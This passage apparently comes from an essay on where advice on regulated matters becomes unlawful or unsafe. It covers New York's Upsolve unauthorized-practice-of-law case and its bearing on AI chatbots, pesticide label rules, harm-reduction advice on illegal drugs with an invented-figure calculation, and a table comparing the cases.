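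Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to help people sued by creditors fill in New York's one-page answer form. The form has a box for each possible defence, such as that the creditor waited too long to sue. The help would be free, and outside experts had reviewed the training guide. John Udo-Okon, a South Bronx pastor who wanted to volunteer, said that people he referred to other agencies often waited until it was too late. But New York treats telling a particular person which boxes to tick as practising law.

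Upsolve argued that the ban violated its right to free speech, and in 2022 a district judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against the programme. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that legal advice is speech, but held that the licensing rule applies whatever the adviser says and so faces only a moderately demanding test. The rule must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

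Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his opinion. Upsolve had said its volunteers would give reliable advice, but Kaplan called this "beside the point", because a court must consider everyone who might give such advice, not just one careful group. He also stressed how much the rule still allows, including posting Upsolve's entire training guide online, with its advice on when to raise each defence.

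The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the 2025 decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports, but the case is back in the Second Circuit on appeal from the dismissal. Shapiro and Burrus, who support Upsolve, say in *Amicus Brief* that the main issue is now whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. Upsolve's lawyers, McNamara and Sanz (2026), argue in *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* that two other federal appeals courts do require evidence for licensing rules that restrict speech. Groups that help poor people disagree about the programme itself. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal services organisations backed the state, while the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, backed Upsolve.

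If Kaplan's reasoning stands, an AI developer in New York couldn't avoid the licensing rule just by proving that its chatbot gives better answers than most lawyers. The developer would do better to argue that the chatbot publishes general information, but in conversation this is hard to separate from advice. "People tick this box when the creditor waited too long to sue" could appear in a guide, while "Your last payment was nine years ago, so tick this box" is advice to one person. But a user who knows the date of the last payment learns almost the same thing from both.

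The distinction between mentioning metformin and recommending it is similar. The reasoning could extend to health care, since the Second Circuit relied on its own earlier decision about licences for mental health counsellors. No court in the Upsolve case had to decide whether software, or the company behind it, can practise a profession. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a pending Illinois case that raises this question about ChatGPT's legal drafting.

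The ruling also doesn't settle what would be best for the person being sued. Telling them to see a lawyer helps little if they can't afford one and free services have long waiting lists. An advisor can still do much of what Upsolve intended by giving the deadline, explaining each box in general terms and warning that people who ignore the papers usually lose. Most defendants lose because they never answer, so a general explanation that gets them to respond could prevent much of the harm.

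### Pesticides and the duty to follow the label

For pesticides, "the label is the law," according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels*. Unlike off-label prescribing, using a pesticide in a way that is inconsistent with its label is an offence under federal law.

The law allows some departures from the label, which EPA covers in its answers to common labelling questions. Unless the label forbids it, a grower may generally use less than the stated dose or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop. If a label lists aphids on tomatoes, for example, a gardener could usually spray the product on tomatoes for whiteflies, but not on lettuce for aphids. The crop matters because it affects how much residue people eat and how long a grower must wait before harvest. Labels also contain instructions for mixing, disposal and keeping workers out of treated fields.

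An advisor should therefore not recommend the spray for lettuce, even if good trials show that it kills aphids there, but it can suggest a product labeled for lettuce. The law is one reason, and the risk to other people is another. A patient who takes metformin off-label bears most of the risk and can agree to it after hearing the facts. The people who pick the lettuce, eat it or live downstream haven't agreed to the risk, and the gardener can't agree for them.

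The advisor can still tell a gardener who has already sprayed the lettuce not to eat, sell or give away the crop, and to ask the local agricultural office what to do with it. This advice protects the people the law is meant to protect, without helping anyone break the law.

### Safety information about illegal drugs

Doctors already use this approach with patients who take illegal drugs. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an April 2026 Petrie-Flom Center article by Etkin and Joralemon, argues that AI systems should do the same. A US doctor who prescribed heroin would face prosecution, but no federal law stops the doctor from explaining how to reduce the risk of an overdose. Addiction specialists' guidelines recommend such counselling, and courts have held that doctors must warn patients about dangerous interactions, including those with illegal drugs a patient already takes.

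People ask chatbots these questions partly because they are ashamed to ask a doctor. The article argues that a blanket refusal is unsafe because it sends people to worse sources. It recommends that AI systems answer questions about interactions or about testing a drug for fentanyl, a powerful opioid that contaminates other drugs, and refer users to addiction services. They should not explain how to make methamphetamine. In general, the article favors giving safety information to people who will use a drug anyway, but not helping anyone obtain it.

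Many questions fall between these examples. Someone who asks how much psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, a beginner should take may already have the drug or may still be deciding whether to take it. An answer would make the first person safer but might encourage the second to try it. Location matters too, because Oregon and Colorado license supervised psilocybin sessions, while federal law still prohibits the drug.

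The effect of answering a drug safety question depends on who is asking, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a drug seriously harms 2% of people who take it without safety information and 1% of those who have it. Suppose also that of 1,000 people who ask about a dangerous interaction, 900 would take the drug anyway and 100 are undecided. Answering would prevent nine serious harms among the 900. Even if the answer persuaded all 100 undecided people to take the drug, it would cause only about one serious harm among them.

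Now suppose 1,000 people ask how to get started, and only 100 would go ahead regardless. A full answer prevents one serious harm among those 100. If it persuades a fifth of the other 900 to try the drug, it causes about 1.8 serious harms among them, which is more than it prevents. An advisor can't know these numbers in a given conversation, but the wording of a question often shows whether someone has already decided. When the wording leaves this unclear, the advisor can give the warnings and leave out the encouragement and practical help.

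The same approach suits people who already inject BPC-157. An advisor can tell them never to share needles, describe the signs of infection, explain that the vial may not match its label and urge them to tell their doctor. Any dose a chatbot suggested would be a guess, and users might trust it more than their own, though some would call suggesting one harm reduction because people who don't get a dose may guess anyway.

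### Comparing the cases

Four features explain most of the differences: whether anyone controls the quality of the product, whether a professional is involved before anyone acts on the advice, whether a mistake could seriously harm other people, and whom the rule protects.

| Case | Quality control | Professional between advice and act | Serious risk to others | Whom the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
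| Metformin for prediabetes, on prescription | Yes | Yes, the prescriber | No | The user |
| BPC-157 from a website | No | No | Little | The user |
| BPC-157 from a compounding pharmacy | Partial | Yes | Little | The user |
| Self-built insulin system | Of the parts, but not the whole | Only for the insulin and devices | Little | The user |
| Unlicensed help with a court form | Not applicable | No, though a court receives the form | Some, if the answer misleads the court | The user and the courts |
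| Pesticide on an unlisted crop | Of the product, but not this use | Usually not | Yes | Mostly others |
| Illegal drugs | No | No | Sometimes, for example from driving | The user and others |

The last column matters most when a user understands the risk and wants to go ahead. If a rule protects only the user, their informed choice is a good reason to give them full information, and sometimes a recommendation. If the rule protects other people, the user's consent can't justify helping them break it, no matter how good the evidence is that the product works.

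The other features affect how much an advisor can responsibly say. Evidence from a trial applies only if the person gets the same product at the same dose, so even a good trial of BPC-157 would not justify recommending a vial from an unknown seller. When there is no professional to catch mistakes, the advisor has to ask more questions or give less specific advice, even about an approved drug, such as metformin prescribed to the person's spouse.

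Supplying one missing feature doesn't make up for the lack of the others. A doctor who prescribes BPC-157 from a compounding pharmacy can examine the patient and ask about other medicines, but no trial has established a dose.
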